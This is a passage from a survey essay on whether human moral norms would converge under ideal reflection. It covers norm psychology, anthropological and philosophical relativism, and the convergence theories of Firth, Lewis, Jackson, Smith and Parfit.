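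The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory allows more variation than a moral grammar but less than the Pac-Man thesis. It developed from Shweder's distinction between an ethics of autonomy, of community and of divinity, which Paul Rozin and his colleagues linked to anger, contempt and disgust respectively. Haidt's foundations include harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. If evolution has prepared people to care about each of these, societies can build different rules on them and weight them very differently, but every moral system should draw on the same short list. Sripada and Stich found it unclear whether the earlier proposals by Shweder and Rozin describe real limits on which norms people can acquire. The prediction about limits in Haidt's theory is rather vague without an account of what people could not learn to moralise.

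Another proposal is that the universal form includes some moral content. Elliot Turiel and other developmental psychologists hold that people everywhere distinguish moral rules, which concern harm, justice and rights, from conventions. In their studies, children as young as three and a half typically judge that harming someone is wrong even if an authority permits it, but that a rule about when to talk in class depends on the teacher. Kelly and Stich argue that a growing body of evidence contradicts this view, and that a single norm system stores both kinds of rules.

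These accounts make different predictions about children raised in a society whose adults had no rule against hurting people. If children only absorb the norms around them, they would have no such rule either, although a bias might bring one back over the generations. If a norm against intentional harm is innate, they would come to condemn harm anyway. If harm is one foundation among several, they might be easily moved by suffering but never form a rule against causing it. Almost every known society has some norm about harm, so the ethnographic record cannot show which prediction is correct.

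### Whether norm psychology is itself learned

Heyes questions whether people are born with any mechanism specifically for norms. Different societies could have developed norms separately, because they all face similar problems of cooperation and all humans have much the same general abilities to learn. The importance of norms does not show that they depend on an innate mechanism either. Reading is important in many societies, but it is far too recent for evolution to have produced a mechanism for it. Learning norms early would be evidence of innateness only if children's surroundings gave them too little information to learn from. Heyes thinks the surroundings are probably rich enough, because adults constantly reveal what they approve of through casual remarks, emotional reactions and deliberate teaching.

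She also cites evidence that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group listened to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave explanations such as "that's not allowed". A mechanism dedicated to norms should be better at telling a rule from a habit. In another study, people learning what a group preferred relied on the same dopamine-dependent processes as people learning which of two boxes earned them points.

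Heyes proposes that young children comply with norms and enforce them through general processes such as reward, habit and a liking for what is familiar. As they grow up, they learn to think explicitly about rules by hearing other people talk about what one ought to do. She calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", a mental skill that, like reading, people acquire from their culture. On her account, people learn from others how to think about norms as well as which norms to hold.

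Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) agree with many of her criticisms but think she underestimates young children. Two- and three-year-olds object to some unfamiliar acts and not others, depending on whether the players had agreed to the rules of a game, whether the offender acted freely, and whether the offender belongs to the group. Many of the studies also controlled for how familiar the actions were. Schmidt and his colleagues suggest a middle position, in which norms grow out of ordinary human abilities that go beyond habit and reward but are not specific to norms. One candidate is shared intentionality, the capacity to act with others towards a common goal.

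Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, replies that researchers have mostly looked for results that fit shared intentionality and rarely tested it against a rival theory with different predictions. Her criticism of the studies is reasonable, but her own theory still has to explain why such young children are so selective.

Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that a single system underlies all norms, and think the processes probably differ between norms and between people. None of these critics denies that people learn most of the content of their norms from the society around them. They disagree about why the form is so similar everywhere.

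### What shared machinery implies for reflection

Even if everyone acquires norms through the same psychological mechanisms, reflection may not lead them to the same norms. One common method of reflection, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, is to look for inconsistencies among one's moral beliefs and revise them until they fit together. A Semai and a Yanomamö could both do this carefully and still disagree, because they would start with different norms and both sets could be consistent.

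A shared standard for judging norms would do more to bring people into agreement. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought people come to prefer principles they could accept whichever role they occupied in a dilemma. Sripada and Stich suggest this preference may be an important and perhaps universal feature of moral reasoning. If so, it would count against one standard for insiders and another for outsiders. But it would not end a feud like the one between the two clans, because their members could all accept the duty of revenge whichever clan they imagined belonging to.

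Reflection might also fail to change the norms that guide people's reactions. Sripada and Stich suspect that the mind keeps "two sets of books", storing the beliefs that people revise by reasoning separately from the norm database, though they admit there is little evidence for this. Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. People still called it wrong even though the usual reasons did not apply, and said things like "I just know it's wrong". If Sripada and Stich are right, two people could reach agreement through argument and still react to real cases as differently as before. Whether that counts as convergence depends on whether ideal reflection would change their reactions too.

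If there is a moral grammar, its fixed principles would probably survive reflection, but so might the settings that differ between cultures. Learning more facts does not lead French and Japanese speakers to adopt the same word order, and it might not lead people to adopt the same moral settings either. If Haidt is right, people could agree after reflection that harm, loyalty and purity all matter and still rank them differently, as in the disputes Wong describes.

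Heyes's account makes convergence less certain in one way, because people who learn from their culture how to think about norms may also learn different standards for what counts as a good reason. But what people learn from others can also spread, so societies that talked with and taught each other for long enough might come to reason about norms in the same way, even if better information alone would not have led them to.

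## The relativist case

Relativists start from differences in the content of moral norms. They can accept that every society has norms about harm, property and kin, and still hold that no amount of information or good reasoning would lead all societies to the same rules. Anthropologists made this case first, especially Franz Boas and his students in the United States. Philosophers later examined more carefully what the anthropologists' evidence could support.

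### Benedict on the normal and the good

Ruth Benedict, one of those students, argued in *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934) that each culture defines what is normal, and that the idea of the normal is a variant of the idea of the good. Her most striking evidence came from two peoples whom other anthropologists had studied.

On the Melanesian island of Dobu, people believed that their neighbours used magic to draw yams out of other people's gardens. They therefore saw a good crop as a sign of theft, and everyone harvested in secret. No woman left her cooking pot untended, for fear of poison. Dobuans did not shun people who were liable to run at others with a knife, but just got out of their way. The man they all considered crazy was cheerful and liked to work and help others.

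Among the Kwakiutl, on the Pacific coast of North America, chiefs competed to humiliate each other by giving away or destroying property, and they treated every misfortune as an insult. When a chief's sister and her daughter did not return from a trip to Victoria, a war party killed seven men and two children in their sleep and came home feeling good. The warriors killed them so that somebody else would mourn, not because they thought these people had caused the two deaths.

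Benedict, an early relativist, compared morality to speech. Each language uses only some of the sounds people can make, and each culture likewise selects from the possible kinds of behaviour, mostly by accident and without reflection. (Brown's universal pools work similarly.) She concluded that local moral conventions have no absolute validity and that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits". But she thought it quite possible that all of humanity shares a "modicum" of right and wrong.

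The Dobuan case is weak evidence of different values, because anyone who believed their neighbours were stealing food by magic would probably become secretive and suspicious too. The Kwakiutl raid is harder to explain by a factual mistake, since the raiders knew their victims were not to blame. However, Benedict was interpreting other people's reports, and in the acknowledgements to *Patterns of Culture* she says she may have taken some interpretations further than the field-workers would have.

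Benedict's definition of "morally good" as "habitual" also implies that anyone who calls one of their own society's customs wrong is contradicting themselves. Yet Benedict hoped that societies would one day examine their own standards critically, which requires a way to judge a habit other than by how many people approve of it.

### The 1947 statement and its successors

In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, another of Boas's students, Melville Herskovits, wrote a "Statement on Human Rights" in response to a UNESCO survey. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, he wrote it in a personal capacity, but it appeared in the journal *American Anthropologist* and came to represent something like the association's official position, although the members never voted on it.

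Herskovits asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without simply stating the values of Western Europe and America. He argued that the idea of "universal human rights" was based on Western ideas of the individual and of private property, and would end up serving imperial aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the statement as a declaration that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's.

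Englund (2016), in *Human rights*, thinks Herskovits was less of a relativist than his reputation suggests. Herskovits noted that slave owners had written some earlier declarations of rights, and he doubted that colonised peoples would trust governments that professed freedom while denying it to them. He also complained that colonial rulers had used cultural differences while overlooking "the hard core of similarities between cultures".

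Most of this evidence concerns power. It gives good reason to suspect that a supposedly universal code may contain the local values of whoever drafted it, but it does not show whether the colonised peoples would have rejected human rights if they had been free to consider them on equal terms. Herskovits's objection to empire also relied on the moral claim that people should be able to live as seems right to them, and he did not restrict that claim to one culture.

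The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. In 1999 its members voted by majority to adopt a declaration that took the Universal Declaration as a "base line". Under the 1999 declaration, the association has a duty to "protest and oppose" when any culture or society denies people the opportunity to realise their full humanity. The 2020 statement describes human rights as inherent in human existence, but it calls earlier attempts to write them down "culture-bound" and says that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation on another.

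The association attributes its 1999 reversal largely to the growing importance of human rights after the Cold War and to anthropologists' activism on behalf of vulnerable indigenous peoples. It does not claim that new fieldwork had found more agreement among societies than Herskovits thought there was. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against descriptive relativism, just as the original statement was weak evidence for it.

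### The argument from diversity

Philosophers who defend relativism need a better argument than the bare fact that codes differ. A reasonably strong version runs as follows:

1. People in different societies make conflicting moral judgments.
2. Some of these conflicts are fundamental, so better information and reasoning would not remove them. (This premise carries the weight.)
3. When a conflict is fundamental, no standard independent of the two sides' moral frameworks makes one of them right and the other wrong.
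4. Some of the conflicting judgments on each side are nevertheless true.
5. Therefore, those judgments are true only relative to a moral framework, and no framework is privileged.

Almost everyone accepts that moral judgments conflict, and Benedict's cases mainly support that. It is much harder to establish that some conflicts are fundamental, which Frankena said the relativist has to show. The remaining premises rule out the rival views that Frankena's premise leaves open.

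Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, shows how little disagreement a relativist needs. It is enough that one moral demand, such as a ban on needless cruelty to animals, applies to one person while another rejects it without being ignorant, confused or irrational, and that the two share no deeper principle that would explain why the demand applies only to the first. The much stronger assumption that, for every demand, somebody could reasonably reject it would rule out universal moral demands, but the weaker assumption is compatible with them.

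Harman's main example is that most middle-class Americans accept a strong demand not to make animals suffer needlessly, while the Hopi whom Brandt studied apparently did not. He also suggests that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain and make no mistake of fact or reasoning. He finds it obvious that such cases exist, although he admits that others will not, and says that neither philosophy nor psychology has produced a strong case against them. But the lack of a refutation does not show that these disagreements are fundamental, and researchers still dispute the field evidence.

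### Agreements and emotions

Harman also gives a reason to think that people who disagree fundamentally are subject to different moral demands. In his view, a moral demand applies to you only if you have a compelling reason to comply, whereas a law can apply to someone who has no reason to obey it. You have such a reason only if, knowing the facts, you could decide to comply by reasoning soundly from your own desires, intentions and beliefs. People who start with different commitments may therefore have reason to accept different demands.

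He thinks these commitments come from tacit agreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that, for Harman, telling someone they ought to do something implies they have motivating reasons to do it, and people are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly agreed with others on how to act. Moral judgments of this kind hold only among those who share the agreement.

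Lomasky (1980) reports in *Relativism and Rights* that Harman uses the same idea to explain why people consider the duty not to harm others weightier than the duty to help them. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but a demanding rule of mutual aid would require the rich and strong to give more help than they could expect to receive. A tacit bargain between strong and weak would therefore produce a strict rule against harm and a milder one about helping. Lomasky does not find this a convincing reason to give up non-relativist ethics. The explanation also accounts for similarities between societies better than differences, because every society has stronger and weaker members who might reach a similar bargain.

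The dispute is over whether moral demands depend on motivation in this way. Frankena replied that a justifying reason, which is a reason to think one ought to do something, differs from a motivating reason. A contented killer could have every justification for stopping but no motive to stop. Harman answers that this distinction is ad hoc, since thinking that one ought to do something already means thinking that one has reason to do it. A realist who accepts Frankena's distinction can grant that the killer would remain unmoved after reflection and still say that he is wrong to kill.

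Jesse Prinz bases his relativism on emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he holds that an act is right or wrong depending on whether an observer has a sentiment of approval or disapproval towards it, and supports this with studies linking moral judgment to emotion. People learn these sentiments from their culture. A Semai child learns to feel ashamed of hitting, while a Yanomamö child may learn to admire a good fighter. As adults, they could watch the same fight, agree on everything that happened and still judge it differently. On Prinz's view, neither would be mistaken.

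Many philosophers object that emotions could accompany every moral judgment without making any of them true, much as fear often accompanies the belief that a dog is dangerous without making the dog dangerous. Even if Prinz is right about truth, people's feelings can change as they learn more, so his account does not show how many moral differences would survive reflection.

Both accounts make it hard to see how people with different moralities can disagree. If one speaker says abortion is wrong relative to her own framework, and another denies that it is wrong relative to his, they are not contradicting each other. Harman answers that relativists normally presuppose a shared morality when they argue. He adds that if they discover they do not share one, they should stop speaking as if they did.

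In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman compares morality to motion, which exists only in relation to some background, whatever people once assumed. He is proposing how relativists should talk about morality and does not claim that everyone already talks this way. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene also doubts that people will reach moral consensus, but he rejects relativism as an account of moral language.

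Another argument for relativism starts from how words get their meaning. Suppose we should interpret people so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true. If two peoples apply "wrong" to different acts even when fully informed, we might conclude that they mean different things by it and that both are right. Dogramaci (2021) criticises such arguments by Harman and Sharon Street. He argues that on some of the most attractive theories of meaning, disagreement doesn't support scepticism about morality or revising our view of it.

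### Can relativists criticise other societies?

The duty to "protest and oppose" in the 1999 declaration may seem incompatible with relativism. If another society's practice is right relative to its own framework, an outsider apparently has no grounds for condemning it. Some relativists have welcomed this as tolerance. Critics are concerned about its effects on people's convictions, a worry that the philosopher Thomas Scanlon called the "fear of relativism", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

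But the rule that we should not interfere with other societies is a moral rule. If relativism is correct, that rule is true relative to some frameworks and false relative to others, so a relativist whose framework condemns slavery everywhere has no general duty to tolerate it. Most philosophers therefore deny that relativism implies tolerance. On the more common version of relativism, we judge even outsiders by our own standards. The well-fed villagers could then condemn the band that abandons its old people and try to stop it.

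They would have to give up the claim that the band is violating a standard that holds for everyone. They could still point out factual mistakes, for example if the band falsely believed that abandoned people felt no pain, or appeal to values the band already accepts.

The objection has more force against Harman. He considers it a misuse of language to judge an agent morally by a morality that the agent does not accept. So if a professional killer makes no error in rejecting the ban on killing, we cannot properly tell him that killing is morally wrong for him. We can hate what he does and lock him up, but many people will think this leaves out the most important thing to say.

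### Whose morality is it?

Michele Moody-Adams objects to treating a culture as a unit with a single moral code. She discusses Mary Midgley's example of a samurai who could kill a stranger arbitrarily. Saying that this was right for him in his time assumes that everyone around him approved. But some of his contemporaries, including those likely to be killed, may have had the experience and the arguments to condemn the practice.

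Benedict's own examples support this objection. The helpful man on Dobu did not share his neighbours' attitudes, and she mentions a minority on the Northwest Coast who found the mood of the returning raiders repugnant. She calls such people deviants because most of their society disagreed with them, but this disagreement does not show that they were morally mistaken. Their existence also suggests that growing up in a culture does not determine what a person will think of its norms.

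Cultures also mix. Benedict looked for isolated peoples because contact had made customs more uniform elsewhere, and Herskovits stressed the long history of influence between societies. Treating cultures as separate can be dangerous as well as inaccurate. Englund recounts that the anthropologist Max Gluckman, who was born in South Africa, distrusted theories that emphasised "obstinate differences" because segregation there relied on treating people as different and therefore inferior.

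A relativist can respond by making moral truth relative to something smaller than a culture. Prinz ties it to the sentiments of the person judging. Harman finds fundamental disagreement within American society, and he thinks one person can accept several conflicting moralities, as Antigone did. This answers the objection about cultures and may strengthen the argument from diversity. If neighbours with the same education and information still disagree, their disagreement is harder to attribute to different circumstances.

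Still, a relativist has to say what makes a smaller framework a morality. In an example from LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, the Kikuyu say that female circumcision is acceptable and the Mbuti say that it is wrong. For both claims to be true, there must be such a thing as being wrong-for-the-Mbuti, and it must be a way of being morally wrong. If the Kikuyu disagree among themselves, the relativist needs to explain which of them determine what is wrong-for-the-Kikuyu. If each person does so separately, a morality becomes hard to distinguish from a set of personal commitments.

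### Wong's limited relativism

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong avoids some of these problems by arguing that people developed moral norms to make cooperation possible and to help individuals live worthwhile lives. Human nature limits which norms can serve these purposes. People are partly selfish and partly caring, for example, so a morality without reciprocity would probably fail because those who helped others would get too little in return. Wong also rejects moralities whose justification depends on falsehoods, such as a caste system that rests on false beliefs about the abilities of the lowest caste.

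This view can accept the moral entries on Brown's list. Like Rachels's account of care for the young, it explains some of them by what any lasting society needs. The same needs allow us to criticise some moralities as inadequate, whatever their members think. Wong also rejects Harman's link between moral demands and motivation, so he does not have to exempt the contented killer from those demands.

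But Wong thinks more than one morality can meet these conditions. One society may prioritize individuals' freedom to choose a career and a spouse, and another the duties of children towards their parents. Both could sustain cooperation, raise children well and avoid relying on false beliefs. Neither human nature nor the need to cooperate would then determine which ranking is correct, and well-informed people could continue to disagree about it.

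Ideal reflection might therefore eliminate many existing norms without leading people to a single morality. The well-fed villagers and the hungry band could both give up their false beliefs and still disagree about drawing lots in a famine.

Wong's conclusion depends on two disputed claims. The first is that several moralities meet the conditions, which he has to establish by examining actual rankings of values and the lives they make possible. The second is that a morality that meets the conditions is true for those who hold it. A realist could agree that two moralities work equally well but deny that working well makes a moral judgment true, since even a false belief about the stars might guide sailors home.

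## The case that ideal reflection would produce agreement

Some philosophers think, contrary to the relativists' prediction, that people who reflected well enough would agree. Several of them define rightness or value by how people would respond under ideal conditions, so moral truth may depend on convergence. This definition doesn't show that people would converge, and the reasons for expecting them to come instead from the record of moral argument, the structure of moral theories, and human biology.

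### Defining right and good by an ideal response

Roderick Firth set out the standard modern version of the ideal observer theory in 1952. He held that calling an act right means claiming that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance by approving. According to a summary by EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, the observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The observer's knowledge covers only non-moral facts because the definition would be circular if he had to know in advance what was right.

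The observer in this definition is any possible being who fits the description, so the definition contains no "we". A Semai and a Yanomamö who argue about a fight are therefore making claims about the same observers, and they really do disagree. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory because it can account for such disagreement, which Harman and Prinz have difficulty doing. But Firth needs all ideal observers to converge, since an act on which they disagreed would be neither right nor wrong. The requirement that the observer be "normal" is also questionable, because what counts as a normal reaction to a fight may depend on where one grew up.

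David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes he had no craving does not value cigarettes. "We" might be all of humanity or only a smaller population whose members have similar dispositions. His definition does not require convergence. If populations would value different things even after imagining them fully, there would be value for this or that population but no value for everyone. He adds that the variety in what people actually value does not show that they would still differ under ideal conditions.

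Frank Jackson defines moral terms by their place in folk morality, the largely unspoken theory that ordinary people use when they judge and argue. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) divide this theory into three kinds of clause. Some connect non-moral descriptions to moral ones, such as "killing is typically wrong". Some connect moral claims to each other, such as "what is best is always permissible". The rest connect moral beliefs to behaviour. For example, people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

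To get a definition, write the whole theory as one long sentence T and replace every moral term in it with a variable. Then:

y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ) is true and y has xᵣ,

where xᵣ is the variable that replaced "right". In words, to be right is to have whichever property fits the place that rightness occupies in the theory. No moral word appears after "if and only if". Jackson applies the formula to mature folk morality, which is what would remain after people had removed its inconsistencies and the attitudes they ought to give up. Jackson and Pettit describe it as the theory "we will end up converging on". If utilitarians could answer all the standard objections to the satisfaction of everyone who thought them through, then maximising happiness would fit the place and the debate would be over.

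"We" are the people who share the meanings of moral words, and Jackson and Pettit want this to include speakers of different languages, such as English and Croatian. Jackson hopes for convergence, and in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) he says that he believes it will occur. If it does not, he says, different groups will have different mature moralities and his claims will hold relative to each. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, points out that even one shared theory might not be enough. If the requirements of folk morality are so weak that some set of properties is bound to meet them, several sets may do so. For example, if people agreed after reflection only on the three clauses above, a utilitarian's idea of rightness and a Kantian's might both fit them.

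Michael Smith's theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994) depends most heavily on convergence. It holds that an act is right in given circumstances if and only if we would all want to do it in those circumstances if we were fully rational, and the want has suitably moral content, such as concern for people's flourishing. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) explains what full rationality involves. The agent has every relevant true belief and no false ones, imagines the options adequately, reasons without mistakes, is not depressed or apathetic, and tries to make her desires coherent and justified. None of these conditions requires her to arrive at a particular desire, because that would make the prediction of convergence trivial.

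Smith's "we" includes every possible rational agent. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith explains why agreement among everyone alive would not be enough. Suppose all actual people wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would be an accident, and the moral facts would be different in a world where people wanted something else, which is a form of relativism. Even one possible rational agent who did not share the others' desires would therefore be a serious problem for Smith's view. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith never adequately answered Harman's case of the successful criminal, who makes no mistake and still has no wish to stop.

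### What fully rational people would have to agree on

Smith measures agreement by the content of desires from each person's own point of view. If each of us wants the larger slice of cake for himself, our desires match in Smith's sense, even though we cannot both satisfy them. Our desires differ if we both want you to have the larger slice, because you want it for yourself and I want it for someone else. Sobel notes that if all fully rational agents wanted only their own pleasure, this would count as a simple case of convergence. So people could converge and still fight, unless their shared desires included concern for others.

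Smith's view allows for differences in taste. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar, because he treats the preference as part of the circumstances. Ideals are harder to handle this way. Someone who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel even in a situation where she would enjoy it. Fully rational people would therefore have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and which are ideals, and then share all their ideals. Sobel gives the example of people who want to dress well even in circumstances where they would no longer care about it, but who don't think that others who don't care are immoral or irrational. On Smith's view, even personal ideals like this would have to disappear or become universal.

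Close relationships are another difficulty. Smith thinks parents have special reasons to help their own children. In *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (2024), Nathan Howard sees an apparent tension between such reasons and a convergence on what is desirable for everyone. Howard proposes rethinking convergence by extending the first-personal character of such reasons. For example, all rational parents might want to look after their own children, although each would be looking after a different child.

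Smith also claimed in 1994 that without convergence nobody would have any reason to do anything. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, since it would mean that a person had no reason to avoid pain unless every other rational agent agreed with her desires. He is right that the claim is too strong, but someone can reject it and still expect people to converge on moral questions.

### Smith's three grounds for optimism

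Smith's first reason for expecting agreement is that people already agree on a lot, though moral disputes draw attention away from this. He finds evidence in words such as "cruel" and "brave", which both describe and evaluate, so people who use them in the same way share many attitudes. Sobel points out, though, that this is evidence about people who already share a moral language. Most of the agreement between societies in Brown's catalogue is about themes rather than specific rules.

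The second ground is that disagreements that once looked just as hopeless have ended, partly through moral argument. Smith's examples are workers' rights, women's rights and democracy. He infers that current disputes would also end if people were fully rational. He thinks the best explanation of this tendency towards agreement is that people are discovering moral truths, which can be known by reasoning but are far from obvious. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, finds similar arguments in several other philosophers. Peter Singer saw moral thought moving since ancient times from impartiality within a group towards impartiality between all groups, and doubted that this was an accident. Michael Huemer cites changes such as the decline of slavery, torture and colonisation, and argues that liberal values have spread because they are correct.

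Hassan objects that people can also come to agree through skilful rhetoric, fear of standing out, or pressure on a minority, so it takes historical work to find out what argument contributed. The induction also has to extend far beyond the historical cases. Even if argument led nineteenth-century neighbours to agree, they already shared a culture, and Smith needs agreement between agents who start as far apart as possible. The question of whether humans would come to share norms requires less, however. Agreement between societies that had begun with very different norms would be good evidence that they would, whatever other possible beings would think.

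Smith's third ground is that many persistent moral disagreements have a defusing explanation, one that traces them to something other than different basic values. One side may be wrong about the facts, reasoning badly, or deferring to an authority it has not examined. The cow-protectors, for example, disagree with others because they believe in the transmigration of souls. This is a good reason not to count every lasting dispute against convergence. But it only shows that some disputes would end, and ideal reflection would also end agreements that rest on a shared mistake, such as the agreement between the two groups that killed their feeble parents.

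Religion raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Smith largely agrees with Derek Parfit's (1984) claims that belief in gods had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely, that non-religious ethics was therefore at a very early stage, and that nobody could yet predict whether people would all agree as they do in mathematics. This is a fair answer to the argument that centuries of disagreement prove agreement impossible. Sobel replies that religious authority also produced a great deal of past agreement. If the record is too short to count against convergence, it cannot support Smith's induction either.

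### Smith's second attempt

In his 2024 paper, Smith calls his earlier attempt to vindicate morality "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers, one a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who thinks right and wrong depend on principles people could justify to each other. Each considers the other's premises, finds reasons to reject them, and arrives at a coherent set of beliefs. To explain why they still disagree, Smith would have to say that at least one of them started from bad premises. But he cannot define good premises as those that lead to the conclusions ideal reasoners share, because he was trying to establish that such conclusions exist.

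Smith now argues from what it is to be an agent. An agent can learn about the world and act to get what it wants, and it can do this well or badly, just as a parasite can be better or worse at living off its host. An ideal agent would do it reliably, over time and among other agents. She might fail if she didn't care about her future abilities and destroyed them, or if other people interfered with her. Smith concludes that an ideal agent, on the best conception, lives among other ideal agents, wants everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and wants not to interfere when they use that ability. Since this follows from being an agent, it would hold for every possible agent who can reflect, including one who began with different desires.

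A critic can accept that such desires make every agent's success more secure and still deny that an agent who lacks them is defective. A tyrant strong enough to dominate everybody seems to get what he wants. Smith answers that the tyrant's success is fragile because it depends on his staying stronger than everyone else. That is true of most tyrants, but the fault lies more in the tyrant's position than in his desires. Even if the argument succeeds, the agreement it produces may be limited. Smith asks only that both desires be suitably strong and leaves the agent to balance them, so ideal agents might still disagree about hard cases.

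### Parfit and the single mountain

Parfit later offered a more definite reason for hope in *On What Matters* (2011). He argues that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, as if their supporters had been climbing one mountain from different sides. In his version of Kant's theory, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists favour the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.

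Parfit starts with the Kantian test. He argues that everyone could rationally choose the principles that would make things go best, because the impartial reasons for choosing them are strong enough even for people who would bear some of the burden. He holds that somebody would have decisive reason to refuse any other set, so the Kantian test selects the rule consequentialist's principles. He adds that if these are the only principles everyone could rationally choose, nobody could reasonably reject them, so Scanlon's test selects them too.

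If Kantians and consequentialists have been defending the same principles without realising it, some of the best evidence against convergence disappears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement, some theorists give special weight to disputes among philosophers who have reflected systematically, presumably because these people have come closest to the ideal conditions.

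But the first step depends on Parfit's view that people have reasons to care about others whatever they want. Someone who thinks, as Harman does, that people's reasons depend on their own desires and commitments can reject it. The theories also agree only after Parfit revises them, and the combined theory excludes act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results. Even people who accepted the combined theory would still need to agree on what makes things go better. Wong's two societies, one of which puts freedom first and the other duty to parents, could both promise to follow the best principles and then choose different ones.

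### From a shared design to shared values

The biological argument starts further back, with the minds that do the reflecting. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, argues that all humans must have nearly the same brain design. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, had made the same case in more detail. It goes as follows:

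1. A complex adaptation, such as an eye, needs many genes that work together.
2. It has to evolve gene by gene. If gene B is useful only to those who have gene A, selection hardly favours B until A is common.
3. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes and each is independently present in 10 per cent of people. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so selection has almost nothing to work on.
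4. Complex adaptations are therefore nearly universal within a species, apart from differences between the sexes and occasional breakdowns.
5. Human brains contain many complex adaptations, so human minds share a design.

"Nearly universal" is perhaps too strong for the intermediate stages. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that B can spread when only a fifth of the population has A, as long as B does no harm without it. Still, the general conclusion fits human anatomy. Tooby and Cosmides note that no two stomachs are the same size or shape, but that everyone's has the same basic plan. They think much of the genetic variation between people exists because it protects them from parasites. They compare people to houses with identical layouts built of wood, brick and stone. The occupants live the same way in all three, but termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the others.

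Yudkowsky's conclusion is about design, and getting from there to shared values takes a further step. Heritable differences in temperament are one obstacle. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that everyone has the same mechanism for regulating aggression but that some people inherit a lower threshold and so have a "shorter fuse". To a biologist this is a small difference of degree, but it could matter more morally, because two people who agreed on every fact might still disagree about whether an insult excuses a blow. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the same point about pity. If everyone feels it but in very different amounts, we can't tell from its universality how much a person would give up for a stranger. Such differences affect how people weigh values, which is where Wong expects disagreement to last.

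However, temperament is a poor explanation of differences between societies. Tooby and Cosmides report that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within groups, 8 per cent between tribes or nations of the same "race", and only 7 per cent between "races". If temperament varies in a similar way, it should differ much more within societies than between them. Ideal conditions might also reduce its effect. Firth's dispassionate observer would not get angry, although he would still need enough feeling to approve or disapprove of anything.

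Learned content is the more serious obstacle to agreement. Tooby and Cosmides themselves distinguish the innate psychology that people share from the psychology they display, which varies because the same mechanisms have received different inputs. Sripada and Stich's account of how children acquire norms describes one such mechanism. A reply in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay concedes that the essay's principle does not hold for ideas and artefacts, which people can redesign in large jumps.

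Reflection would give adults from different societies the same new information, but it might not erase what they learned as children. Diet determines whether a female ant becomes a queen or a worker, but feeding a grown worker like a queen does not turn her into one. If early moral learning is similarly irreversible, two people with the same innate design could respond differently to the same facts for the rest of their lives. But it may be more like learning the way around a town, where better information corrects earlier mistakes, and in that case reflection should lead them to agree. We can't settle which is right from the genetics of complex adaptations.

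A third reader thought that psychological unity was part of the case for coherent extrapolated volition, since it suggests that human desires overlap a great deal. But the reader noted that people who all want to promote their own interests want conflicting things. The biological argument does provide a common starting point, because it makes it unlikely that any society lacks the basic capacity for fear, pity or attachment. Members of different societies should therefore usually be able to understand what matters to each other.

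### What each argument needs

Some of these arguments need agreement among all possible agents, while others need it only among humans.

| Argument | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | All possible ideal observers react alike to the same act, whatever upbringing counts as "normal" |
| Lewis's dispositional theory, if it is to give values for everyone | People in every society would want to want the same things once they had fully imagined them |
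| Jackson's mature folk morality | Moral debate would end in one theory, detailed enough for only one set of properties to fit it |
| Smith's formula of 1994 | Every possible fully rational agent would share the same ideals, whatever it wanted at first |
| Smith's three grounds | Good reasoning produced much of the past agreement, and the disputes that remain are of the same kind as those that ended |
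| Smith's argument from agency | Agents who lack the two desires are defective, and ideal agents balance them in similar ways |
| Parfit's single mountain | Everyone has strong impartial reasons whatever they want, and people would agree on which outcomes are better |
| Psychological unity | Shared mechanisms lead people from different starting norms to the same judgments when they have the same information, and differences in temperament are too small to matter |

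## Greene's case against expecting moral consensus

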